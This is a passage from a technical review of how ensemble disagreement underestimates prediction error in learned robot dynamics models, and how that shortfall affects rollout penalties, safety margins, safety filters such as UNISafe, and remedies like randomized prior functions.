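In the drag example, an engineer could set $h$ to the disagreement at a speed of 4, and the policy would stop there. But the disagreement doesn't show that 4 is the right place to stop, so the engineer would need measured errors or trials at different speeds.

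Frauenknecht and colleagues' method also stops rollouts, and their theorem shows what such a stop has to achieve. If rollouts stay inside a region of the state space, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the true return is at least the model's return minus

$$C=2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t(t+1)\Delta .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the true and predicted next-state distributions in the region. For ten undiscounted steps with rewards of at most 1, a $\Delta$ of 0.01 gives a $C$ of 1.1. A $\Delta$ of 0.1 gives 11, which is more than the maximum total reward of 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

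Because $\Delta$ is a maximum, a single place with a large error is enough to break the guarantee, however accurate the model is on average. Calculating $\Delta$ would require the true dynamics, so the practical method defines the region by low disagreement between members. An error shared by all members increases $\Delta$ without increasing their disagreement, so the method would continue the rollout.

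### Testing uncertainty measures on exploitative policies

Most tests of uncertainty estimates use recorded data, which no planner selected to exploit the model's errors. In 2021, Lu and colleagues designed a test that uses the states and actions optimization finds. They trained policies in learned models for 500 iterations without any penalty, then kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They ran these policies in the models to generate trajectories, loaded each state and action into the original simulator, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

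The table shows the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the squared error on two simulated robots. For comparison, Lu and colleagues also tested the models on recordings from policies other than the ones that produced the training data.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploitative policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
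| Ensemble standard deviation, including noise | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference, as in MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Difference between one member and the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A sixth measure, the ensemble variance, ranked errors almost exactly as the standard deviation did. On HalfCheetah, the ranking became clearly worse for the errors that matter most to a policy, while on Hopper the three better measures hardly changed. One would expect the drop on HalfCheetah if optimization favoured errors that the members share, but the test can't separate that from other effects of unfamiliar states.

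The ensemble standard deviation was better at finding very large errors. It ranked a step from the worst 1% above one from the other 99% in 93% of comparisons. It would still raise many false alarms, since its precision averaged over all thresholds was only 25%. It was worse at identifying steps far from the training data, and Lu and colleagues found that successful penalties could be low there. They regard this as a possible advantage, because a model can be accurate where it has no data.

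No number of members was best in general. Adding members improved or reduced the correlation, depending on the robot, the data and the measure. An automatic search that could choose from 1 to 15 members for each of twelve tasks chose from 6 to 13. On the six tasks where it chose the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the best weight ranged from 1 to 37, so an engineer couldn't have copied the weight from one task to another.

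Penalties based on the ensemble also gave good policies. With 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and an automatically adjusted penalty weight, the average score was 49, compared with 34 for MOPO. Tuning every setting separately for each task raised the average to 65. These gains came from several changes at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure.

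The exploitative policies trained without a penalty, so they could use errors of both kinds. A penalty would have steered them away from many errors with high disagreement. The correlation among the remaining errors could have been much lower than 0.61, but Lu and colleagues didn't measure it.

### How large a penalty ANYmal needed

Li and colleagues tested several penalty weights on ANYmal D, using a model trained on recordings of an expert walking policy. For each weight, they trained a policy in the model, then compared its reward in the model with its performance on the real dynamics.

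| Penalty weight | In the model | On the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High reward | Collisions, or failure to walk at all |
| 1.0 | Steadily rising reward, with disagreement under control | Effective walking |
| 2.0 or more | Policy confined to states with low disagreement | Standing still, or small movements with little effect |

The results show that penalizing disagreement can determine whether a policy walks or fails, but the useful range of weights was narrow. The best tested weight was twice the highest weight at which the policy failed through overconfidence and half the lowest at which it failed through caution. Researchers could not have identified the right weight from reward in the model, because the policies with small penalties scored highly there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight may need adjusting for each task.

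Their comparison across robots is consistent with this. Methods without an uncertainty penalty caused falls and collisions in walking tasks with ANYmal and the G1 humanoid. These methods did better with a robot arm when the recordings covered enough of the task, which would leave the policy fewer unfamiliar states to exploit.

The weight of 1.0 is also specific to this ensemble. Singh found that the released model's spread was far smaller than its error, so the weight has to make up for some of that shortfall as well as balance reward against risk. If an engineer removed members or had them share more layers, the same weight could give a penalty weak enough for the policy to fail again.

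### Planning with and without a stop

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a planner to trained policies. The planner uses the model learned during training to try to improve the policy's next action, without changing any network. It moves each predicted state a short distance in the direction that most reduces its predicted value, so that the chosen action also works under somewhat worse conditions. It ends a rollout when MOReL's measure of pairwise disagreement exceeds a threshold.

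The tests changed the damping and gearing of a simulated arm (Reacher) and the torso mass and friction of the one-legged Hopper. With the stop in place, the planner made the policies more robust to these changes. When Herremans and colleagues removed the stop in a test on Reacher, performance fell below that of the original policy alone. The rollouts on Reacher were only five steps long, so a planner can find harmful errors even in short predictions.

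This is direct evidence that disagreement can prevent a planner from doing damage, although it comes from one simulated arm and five training runs. Herremans and colleagues also set the threshold by hand. They increased the size of the state changes until performance on the unchanged task collapsed, lowered the threshold to restore it, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. The threshold therefore reflects observed failures as well as disagreement. Its final value was 0.05 for Reacher and 5.0 for Hopper.

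The deliberate changes to the predicted states don't depend on disagreement between the members, so they might also protect against errors the members share, if those errors are smaller than the chosen distance. The experiments measured only total reward, so they did not test this.

### Whether a penalized policy still exploits the model

Some evidence suggests that the remaining exploitation can be small. In MOReL's experiments, policies trained without the stop began to get worse after a few hundred updates. For policies trained with it, the predicted value never rose much above the true value. If these policies had found large shared errors in their favour, the predicted value should have been clearly too high, unless the penalty for reaching HALT cancelled the overestimate. A small ensemble of four members was therefore enough in those tasks.

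Another argument for the spread is that training doesn't always eliminate it. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, disagreement on an unfamiliar input stays above zero. Further training can bring the members' predictions together only as far as it changes their weights, so if the predictions start far enough apart, some disagreement remains. But the theorem doesn't show that the disagreement is as large as the error. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) likewise notes that the accuracy of disagreement depends on the trained ensemble.

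Lu and colleagues' replay method could directly measure exploitation of shared errors if researchers applied it to policies trained with a penalty. They would replay the imagined trajectories in the true simulator, select the steps with low spread, and compare the errors there with errors at equally low spread in held-out recordings. If the policy had found shared errors, the predicted values would be too high more often, or by a larger margin, on its trajectories than in the recordings. Repeating the test with different ensemble sizes and amounts of policy training would show how much a larger ensemble reduces the overestimate and how much longer training increases it.

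## What the shortfall does to safety margins

To keep a robot away from a wall, a controller uses the ensemble's spread to decide how the robot should move. If the spread is smaller than the prediction error, the robot can pass closer to the wall than the engineer intended. How much closer depends on the rule the controller applies to the spread.

### Three decision rules

Suppose a robot must keep its position below a limit $p_{\max}$, such as the edge of a platform. The ensemble members predict positions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$, with average $\bar\mu$ and spread $d$. One rule tightens the constraint by a multiple $k$ of the spread, so the controller accepts a plan only if

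$$\bar\mu+k\,d\le p_{\max}.$$

The distance $kd$ is the safety margin, and any error in the size of the spread changes it in proportion.

A threshold rule compares the disagreement $u$ about a proposed action with a fixed value $\epsilon$, and a backup policy takes over if the disagreement is higher:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } u(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\epsilon,\\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{if } u(s,a_{\text{task}})>\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

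This rule needs a good ranking more than the right size. The controller still has to check separately whether the predicted position is safe.

Under the every-member rule, the controller accepts a plan only if all members predict a safe outcome:

$$\max_m \mu_m\le p_{\max}.$$

A margin set by the highest prediction in the ensemble has no multiplier to choose, but it grows with the number of members. If the predictions are Gaussian, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the distribution's mean, the highest of five 1.16 and the highest of two 0.56. Cutting the ensemble from ten members to two therefore shrinks the average margin by almost two-thirds, even if no other setting changes.

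### A margin of two spreads

In an invented example, the error in the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.40 metres, but the ensemble reports a spread of 0.15 metres. The controller keeps a margin of two spreads, or 0.30 metres. If a plan goes right up to the tightened limit, the robot crosses the real limit whenever it ends up more than 0.30 metres beyond its predicted position. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of this is

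$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{0.30}{0.40}\right)=1-\Phi(0.75)\approx 23\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. Only errors towards the limit count, so the calculation uses one side of the curve. With a correct spread of 0.40 metres, the margin would be 0.80 metres and the chance 2.3%.

If the error is $\rho$ times the spread, a margin of $k$ spreads leaves a $1-\Phi(k/\rho)$ chance of violation. Singh had to multiply the ANYmal model's spread by 6.6 at the first predicted step and by 31 over 100 steps. With a margin of two spreads, the chance of violation is 38% for $\rho=6.6$ and 47% for $\rho=31$, compared with 50% for a controller with no margin.

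The every-member rule does no better in this example. With a spread of 0.15 metres, five members give an average margin of 0.17 metres and a violation chance of about 33%, compared with about 42% for two members.

The chance of at least one violation also grows when a robot repeats a manoeuvre. Over ten passes with independent errors, it is 21% if each pass has a 2.3% chance of a violation, and 92% if each has a 23% chance.

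The members' shared error may also have a consistent direction, which breaks the assumption that errors centre on zero. Suppose predictions fall 0.20 metres short on average and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.35 metres. The root-mean-square error is still 0.40 metres, but the chance of violation rises from 23% to 39%.

The errors may also have heavy tails, as in the ANYmal model, meaning that very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. Heavy tails do the most harm when the margin is wide enough to make violations rare. An example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled here to a standard deviation of 0.40 metres. Only 14% of its errors fall beyond 0.30 metres, fewer than with the bell curve, because more of them are small. But if an engineer widened the margin to 1.60 metres, there would be one violation in about 320 passes, instead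 of the one in about 30,000 expected from the bell curve.

For ANYmal, 16% of outcomes over 100 steps fell more than two rescaled spreads from the prediction. If they were split evenly between the two sides, even a safety margin of two rescaled spreads would fail about 8% of the time instead of 2.3%.

### Why one larger multiplier is a poor repair

A margin of 5.3 spreads would bring the violation chance in the example back to 2.3%, but that multiplier is right only where the error is 2.7 times the spread. The next table adds two more invented cases, one on a familiar floor and one at a later point in the same rollout.

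| Situation | Error | Spread | Violations at 2 spreads | At 5.3 spreads | At 10 spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar floor | 0.06 m | 0.04 m | 9% | 0.02% | Practically none |
| Unfamiliar turn | 0.40 m | 0.15 m | 23% | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| Same turn, later in the rollout | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 34% | 14% | 2.3% |

A multiplier of 5.3 gives a wider margin than necessary on the familiar floor, yet the robot still violates the limit 14% of the time later in the rollout. A multiplier of 10 corrects the margin for the later prediction but widens the margin on the familiar floor to 0.40 metres, when 0.12 would be enough. In a corridor 1.4 metres wide, a centred robot 0.6 metres wide has exactly 0.40 metres on each side, so the controller would accept only a perfectly centred path, even on the familiar floor.

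The multipliers for small ensembles don't correct this shortfall, since they don't account for errors the members share. A planner makes the problem worse, because the tightened constraint leaves it more room wherever the members agree, even if they all make the same error.

### Setting a threshold from familiar data

Engineers usually have plenty of familiar data but few examples of the situations a veto is meant to catch. They can measure how often the controller vetoes a familiar action by mistake (a false alarm), but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar action with a bad outcome (a missed alarm).

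Suppose the spread on familiar data averages 0.04 metres with a standard deviation of 0.01. A threshold of 0.056 metres then gives false alarms on 5% of steps. If an unfamiliar manoeuvre raises the average spread to 0.15 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the veto catches 99% of steps. If another manoeuvre raises the average only to 0.05 metres and the standard deviation stays at 0.01, the veto catches 26%. If the members agree more closely than usual and the average falls to 0.03 metres, it catches 0.4%. The threshold and the false-alarm rate are the same in all three cases, because the engineer calculated both from familiar data alone.

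The last case is realistic, since disagreement also decreased on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. Reducing an ensemble can cause a similar failure. If shared layers suppress disagreement only on unfamiliar inputs, the false-alarm rate stays the same while missed alarms increase.

Seo and colleagues measured both kinds of error for UNISafe on a simulated car. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failure states. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which derives a limit from held-out data, in this case 500 familiar drives. The method ensures, with at least 95% probability, that another familiar drive has at most 5% of its steps above the threshold.

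| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| As calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

The disagreement score of the car's ten-member ensemble levels off at about 2.3, so a change of 0.3 is fairly small. An engineer who looked only at false alarms would prefer the raised threshold, because it correctly classifies more of the safe states. Seo and colleagues could count the missed alarms only because they knew the car's equations and could use them to calculate which states were unsafe. The calibrated threshold worked well here, but its guarantee covers only familiar drives.

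### A veto that looks ahead

A plain threshold may act too late, since a moving car can't always stop before it leaves familiar territory. UNISafe therefore calculates whether the robot can still avoid trouble later. Seo and colleagues first give each state a score,

$$\ell=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative for failures that the world model recognises and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The score is also negative whenever the disagreement $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is then

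$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. A negative $V$ means that even the best sequence of actions leads to a known failure or to excessive disagreement. The controller switches to the backup policy when the value after the proposed action falls to a small positive limit.

In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car faced the obstacle but could still turn away, it stayed safe 82% of the time with the disagreement term and 63% without it. Over roughly 10,000 starting states, it stayed safe 97% of the time with the term and 98% without it, so the term helped only in the difficult cases. With 500 or more random drives, the two versions classified safe and unsafe states equally well.

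Seo and colleagues then used five-member ensembles with robot arms. In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitated successful attempts. In a harder version, they changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. On a real arm, they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower.

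| Test | Failures with no filter | With a filter that ignores disagreement | With UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, usual blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Learned policy, changed blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitating policy, usual blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Imitating policy, changed blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |
| Jenga replays | 100%, by selection | 82% | 8% | Not reported |

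UNISafe reduced failures in every test. In the simulated tests, it also increased the share of attempts that succeeded, so it didn't prevent failures there only by stopping the arm from acting. The Jenga tower had the same layout as in training, so the Jenga result is evidence more about dangerous actions than about unfamiliar surroundings.

The changed blocks come closest to a test outside the training data. With them, the share of actions the filter overrode barely changed for the learned policy, from 38% to 40%, and fell from 38% to 22% for the imitating policy. One might expect the filter to step in more often if the disagreement had responded to the new physics. These shares also depend on what each policy tried to do, so they are only a rough indication, but the filter may have helped mainly by being cautious in general. The experiment also changed size, weight and friction together,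 although a camera can see only the size.

The same kind of disagreement was much less effective as a reward penalty. A policy that Seo and colleagues trained with such a penalty failed in 63% of attempts with the usual blocks and 95% with the changed ones. Adding UNISafe reduced the failures to 26% and 36%, respectively, but 33% and 23% of attempts then went unfinished.

If even the backup action produces too much disagreement, UNISafe can stop the robot. In the Jenga task, it continued when the target block had a different colour but stopped when the camera image differed greatly from the training data. Stopping is reasonable for an arm beside a tower, but a walking robot that stops mid-stride could fall.

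Seo and colleagues don't guarantee that the whole filter is safe. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. They also acknowledge that a transition can look familiar while the prediction is wrong, as happened with Cao and Bansal's simulated car.

### Barrier functions and the every-member rule

A control barrier function $h$ is positive where a robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. In its simplest form, the controller allows only actions that satisfy

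$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. A small $\alpha$ makes the robot brake early. A large $\alpha$ lets it approach obstacles quickly, but the controller may then find that no action within the motors' limits satisfies the condition.

Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use an ensemble of four networks to adjust $\alpha$ while the robot moves. For each candidate value, the members predict a risk score for the next stretch of motion and the time the robot would spend moving slowly. The controller first discards candidates on which the members disagree too much, using the same measure of disagreement as UNISafe. It then applies a version of the every-member rule:

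$$\max_m\,(\mu_m+2.67\,\sigma_m)\le\bar\phi .$$

$\mu_m$ is the risk score that member $m$ predicts, $\sigma_m$ is the noise it predicts, and $\bar\phi$ is the highest acceptable risk. For a bell curve, $\mu_m+2.67\sigma_m$ is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. The controller chooses the remaining candidate with the least predicted slow time.

The simulated tests covered a wheeled robot, two quadrotor models and a car-like vehicle, with 1,000 trials each. Kim and colleagues recorded no collisions with the best-performing version of their method, and the robots reached the goal in 93% to 99.7% of trials. No collisions in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3% for each vehicle. With a small fixed $\alpha$, the wheeled robot collided in 43% of trials and the car-like vehicle in 93%. With a large fixed $\alpha$, the controller ran out of permitted actions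 in 37.5% to 100% of trials, depending on the vehicle.

These trials used new arrangements of 24 to 60 obstacles, but the vehicles kept the same equations of motion. The barrier condition uses those equations directly, so the ensemble affects only the choice of $\alpha$ and does not predict where the vehicle will go. A controller that relied on learned dynamics would have less protection from a wrong prediction. The main comparisons do not show how much the disagreement check contributed, because both tested versions of the method included it.

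Kim and colleagues prove that the disagreement check accepts at least 95% of familiar trajectories in full. They also prove that the chosen $\alpha$ has an acceptable risk with at least 99% probability under every member's prediction. If all four members underestimate the risk, the second guarantee still holds for their predictions but not for the vehicle. When no candidate passes the checks, the controller can gradually reduce $\alpha$, but doing so has no safety guarantee.

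### Learning without leaving the certain region

A robot that learns by trial and error has to visit new states, so a fixed veto would prevent it from improving. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), lets the permitted region grow as data accumulate. It uses an ensemble of seven members and calls a state and action certain if

$$H\le\lambda,$$

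where $H$ measures the prediction's epistemic uncertainty. The threshold $\lambda$ comes from the current model's training data.

Dyna-SAuR trains a safety filter inside the learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step inside the region that is both safe and certain, and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. On the real task, the filter replaces a rejected action with the nearest permitted one. The robot then collects new data with the filter active, and the method retrains the ensemble, the filter and the control policy.

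On CartPole, where a simulated cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On both CartPole and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the comparison methods. These counts exclude any failures in the initial data, which came from 30,000 steps on CartPole and 4 million on Walker without safety constraints. An engineer with a physical robot would need a safe source for that data.

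The researchers also checked whether the models' predictions on CartPole were accurate where the models were certain. They compared the models from the first five rounds of one training run with the true simulator, on two grids of 6,561 states with 32 actions in each state. Every state-action pair classified as certain had a one-step error below 0.01. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one, so the threshold was conservative.

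In this test, agreement among the members was therefore a reliable sign of accuracy. But CartPole's state has only four numbers, and each grid varied only two of them. The test also covered only single steps, whereas the filter predicts about 100 steps ahead. There was no equivalent check on Walker, whose state has 17 numbers.

Dyna-SAuR reached states far from its initial data, but it retrained on new measurements as the permitted region expanded, and the physics never changed. The method's safety carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate everywhere in the region classed as certain. If the cart's wheels began to stick, the filter could keep treating the old motion as certain.

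### Penalising spread while driving

Sampling-based controllers for cars test many steering and throttle sequences, much as the planner in PETS does. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) adds a gradual penalty and a hard penalty for uncertainty, so that the controller avoids very uncertain plans. Its uncertainty measure includes the noise each ensemble member predicts, because a car can go out of control on a surface where the model has learned that the car's motion is unpredictable.

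Kalaria, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Agile Mobility with Rapid Online Adaptation via Meta-learning and Uncertainty-aware MPPI*, use only a gradual penalty. The cost of each predicted step is

$$\gamma\sigma^2+(x-x_{\text{ref}})^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the members' predictions, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the desired state and $\gamma$ is a chosen weight. This cost sets no limit on risk. The controller can still prefer an uncertain plan if it follows the track closely enough, so the formula doesn't give a violation chance that an engineer could compare with the 23% in the earlier example.

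In simulation, the car drove around an oval while its model retrained on the latest measurements. The penalty reduced the average sideways error from 0.33 to 0.22 metres over ten sets of vehicle properties. Without the penalty, the error sometimes jumped because the recent data contained only left turns. The model then wrongly predicted that steering right would also turn the car sharply, and the controller acted on that prediction.

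Kalaria and colleagues also drove a small radio-controlled car under changed conditions, comparing their full method with a version that had no uncertainty penalty.

| Change to the car or surface | Sideways error without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tape on the tyres | 0.24 m | 0.14 m |
| Mat on the floor | 0.15 m | 0.12 m |
| Towed weights | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Plastic tyres | 0.18 m | 0.12 m |
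| Steering pulled to one side | 0.19 m | 0.13 m |

The physics changed in these tests, and the penalty helped in four of the five conditions. But both versions kept retraining on the car's recent driving, so the model could learn the new grip from measured outcomes. If the simulation results carry over, the spread helped mainly by discouraging steering commands missing from the recent data. The paper doesn't give the number of ensemble members, and it measures tracking error instead of how often the car crossed a safety limit.

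## Ways to recover the missing uncertainty

Each cause of the shortfall needs its own remedy. A controller with too few ensemble members can run extra members on only its final candidate plans. Error that all members share requires something outside ordinary training, such as added random functions, a measure of distance from the data, or a record of past errors. Accumulated error needs a correction that depends on how far ahead the model predicts. A change in the physics may be detectable only from what the robot observes after it acts.

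### Rechecking a short list of plans

A planner can score all candidate plans with two members of a five-member ensemble, keep the best ten, and run the other three members on those ten only. With 1,000 plans of 30 steps, the screening takes 60,000 model evaluations and the recheck adds 900, compared with 150,000 for running all five members on every plan. The controller then drops any plan that breaks a constraint or exceeds the limit on disagreement between members, and carries out the best of the rest. If none of the ten passes, the controller needs a backup action.

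The recheck saves arithmetic but adds delay, because it can't start until the screening finishes. In a 20-millisecond cycle, predicting 30 steps twice leaves 0.33 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.67 for predicting them once.

The extra members are useful partly because the planner didn't use them to choose the plan. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the shared error and each member's own deviation both have a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the plan with the highest average prediction from two members, that prediction is 3.97 too high on average, with 2.65 from shared error and 1.32 from the two members' own deviations. The three new members' deviations still average zero, so their predictions are only 2.65 too high on average, though rechecking can't remove this shared error. Averaging all five members would add back 0.53 of the error, so the controller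 should estimate the plan's value from the new members alone.

Because the recheck covers few plans, it can use methods that are too slow for the screening. On ANYmal, it could use five complete networks instead of five heads on one trunk, and run each network forward on its own predictions. Ten plans would then take 1,500 evaluations, and the spread between networks would include some of the accumulated error.

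As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this procedure on a planner with a learned dynamics model. The closest evidence comes from image classification. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia, 2023) runs additional ensemble members only on images whose uncertainty is close to the threshold for accepting or rejecting a prediction. On image sets the size of ImageNet, this gave better uncertainty estimates than a larger single model for the same computation.

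Rechecking only the plans whose measured spread is near the threshold would be risky with just two dynamics models in the first stage. Suppose a controller rechecks plans whose measured spread is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the threshold. If a plan's true spread is 1.5 times the threshold and the models' predictions are Gaussian, the spread measured from two models will fall below that range 26% of the time, and the controller will accept the plan without a recheck. With three models, this would happen 11% of the time. Rechecking every plan on the short list avoids this problem.

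*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) describes a related scheme that stops as soon as the members of a small ensemble agree. This saves computation on easy inputs, but the scheme would also stop on any plan where the members make the same error.

The short list should probably include plans from earlier rounds of the search, because the plans from the last round could all exploit errors in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In one example, the plan's predicted cost fell throughout the search, but its real cost began to rise after the eleventh round.

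Before relying on a reduced ensemble, an engineer can measure offline how much uncertainty it misses. The engineer runs the planner with the reduced ensemble on many recorded situations, then evaluates the chosen plans with the full ensemble. If the full ensemble rejects 80 of 1,000 chosen plans and the reduced one rejects only 50 of those 80, the reduced ensemble misses 30 rejections, or 3% of all decisions. Finding no missed rejections in 300 independent decisions would still allow a true rate of up to about 1%. Familiar and unfamiliar situations need separate counts, since an ensemble with a shared trunk may miss few rejections in familiar situations but many in unfamiliar ones. Because the test only compares the two ensembles, it can't detect errors they share.

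If a robot uses its dynamics model only during training, an ensemble with many members adds no computation during operation. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* describes a method that draws a smaller ensemble from a pool of 100 separately trained dynamics models to generate training rollouts.

### Fixed random functions

Members that start near zero agree about whatever the data leave undetermined. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, force them apart by giving each member a random function $p_k$ that training never changes. A second network, $f_k$, then learns whatever makes the sum fit the data:

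$$\mu_k(x)=f_k(x)+\beta\,p_k(x).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the random function $p_k$, called a prior. Near recorded inputs, $f_k$ learns to cancel $p_k$, so the members' predictions agree. Further away, $f_k$ may not cancel $p_k$, and the remainder differs between members.

In the earlier linear example, the second input was always zero in the data, and five members were wrong by 4 at a new input, but their predictions had a spread of 0.4. Giving each member a prior whose second weight has a standard deviation of 1 would raise the spread to about 4. Weight decay would no longer remove this spread, because it shrinks only the trained weights and the prior's weights stay fixed. But standard deviations of 0.25 and 2 would fit the data just as well and give spreads of about 1 and 8.

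Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, the method can give exact draws from the Bayesian posterior. Each member adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the recorded outcomes, giving $\tilde y_i$, and draws prior weights $\tilde\theta$ with variance $\lambda$. Its final weights are

$$\tilde\theta+\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-x_i^{\mathsf T}(\tilde\theta+\theta)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\Big].$$

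The draws are exact for the prior variance $\lambda$ the engineer supplied. If $\lambda$ is too small, the spread is too small as well.

Priors also behave better than dropout as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues show that repeating every record in a dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged, so a dropout ensemble has the same spread after a thousand identical observations as after one. With priors and noisy outcomes, the spread at an input shrinks as observations there are repeated.

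A prior can restore some of the information a shared trunk discards if the prior takes the raw input instead of the trunk's features. In the earlier example, ANYmal's trunk kept only the average of two knee torques, so torques of 40 and 0 looked the same as 20 and 20. In training the two torques were always equal, so each head could learn to cancel its prior from the average alone. At 40 and 0, the priors would output new values that the heads could not cancel, so the members' predictions would differ. A prior with 500 units that takes only the latest 57 state and action numbers would add about 51,000 weights per member, slightly more than one of ANYmal's heads has.

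The form of the random prior function affects where the spread appears. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained several models on clusters of points with gaps between them. An ordinary ensemble of ten lost its spread in the gaps, and so did a model whose priors were random ReLU networks. Those priors were nearly straight lines across the whole range, which may explain the failure, since cancelling a straight line at two clusters also cancels it between them.

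A third model kept its spread in the gaps. Its priors were sums of $m$ random waves,

$$p(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^{\mathsf T}x+b_i),$$

with random phases $b_i$ and with frequencies $\omega_i$ drawn, in the usual case, from a bell curve of standard deviation $1/\ell$. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far the input must move before the function changes noticeably. If training cancelled such a prior as an exact Gaussian process would, the spread at distance $r$ from a single noiseless record would be

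$$\beta\sqrt{1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}} .$$

At a distance of 1, the added spread is $0.99\beta$ for $\ell=0.5$, $0.47\beta$ for $\ell=2$ and $0.10\beta$ for $\ell=10$. The engineer therefore chooses both how large the added spread can become and how quickly it grows with distance. Because it never exceeds $\beta$ by much, it can't match an error that keeps growing, such as the one in an earlier example where the members extended squared drag in a straight line.

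Neither group tested priors on a dynamics model. They used them for value functions and exploration, where the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues reached more new states and earned higher returns than strong competing methods. An exploration bonus depends mainly on ranking states correctly by uncertainty, so these results don't show that the spread would be wide enough for a safety margin.

### Training members to disagree

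Training can also reward disagreement directly, on inputs that have no recorded outcome. Anumasa and colleagues attached five heads to each frozen trunk and blurred 30% of the training images at random. The heads learned the right answers on the clean images. On the blurred ones, the loss fell as their predictions moved apart:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}-0.3\,D_{\text{blurred}},$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between each head's prediction and the mean of all five. Three trunks with five heads each then detected unfamiliar images from two other collections as well as or better than five complete networks did. They used 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer trunk evaluations.

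The method adds no computation when running the heads, but someone has to choose the artificial inputs. Anumasa and colleagues first tested nine ways of altering inputs on an ensemble of five complete networks, and chose blur because it made that ensemble the most uncertain. For a robot, an engineer might combine a recorded state with an action from a different record. Some of those combinations would have predictable outcomes, and training members to disagree on them would cause false alarms.

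The divergence among five classifiers can't exceed $\log 5$, about 1.6, but the velocities predicted by dynamics models can differ without limit, so a loss that simply rewarded their variance could keep pushing them apart. One fix is to penalise the difference between the spread and a target value $d^*$ on the artificial inputs, but then the engineer's choice of $d^*$ determines the uncertainty reported there.

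### Members with different designs

Giving ensemble members different designs can expose errors specific to one design. Kahle and Zipoli tried mixing activation functions on their two-atom problem, but this helped only at long distances. Mixing activation functions adds little run time. Members with different layer sizes would be harder to evaluate in one batch, which could slow them down on a graphics card.

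For the same two atoms, Kahle and Zipoli also sampled 100 networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior, and found evidence that such samples can give better uncertainty estimates than an ensemble. The sampling needed thousands of steps even for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and ten training points. The result also depended on settings they chose, including the width of the prior over the weights. They conclude that ensembles need calibrating for each system and each network design.

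### Distance from the training data

A distance score ignores disagreement and measures how unusual the input is. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, first turns the input into features $\phi(x)$. If the features of the training data have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score is

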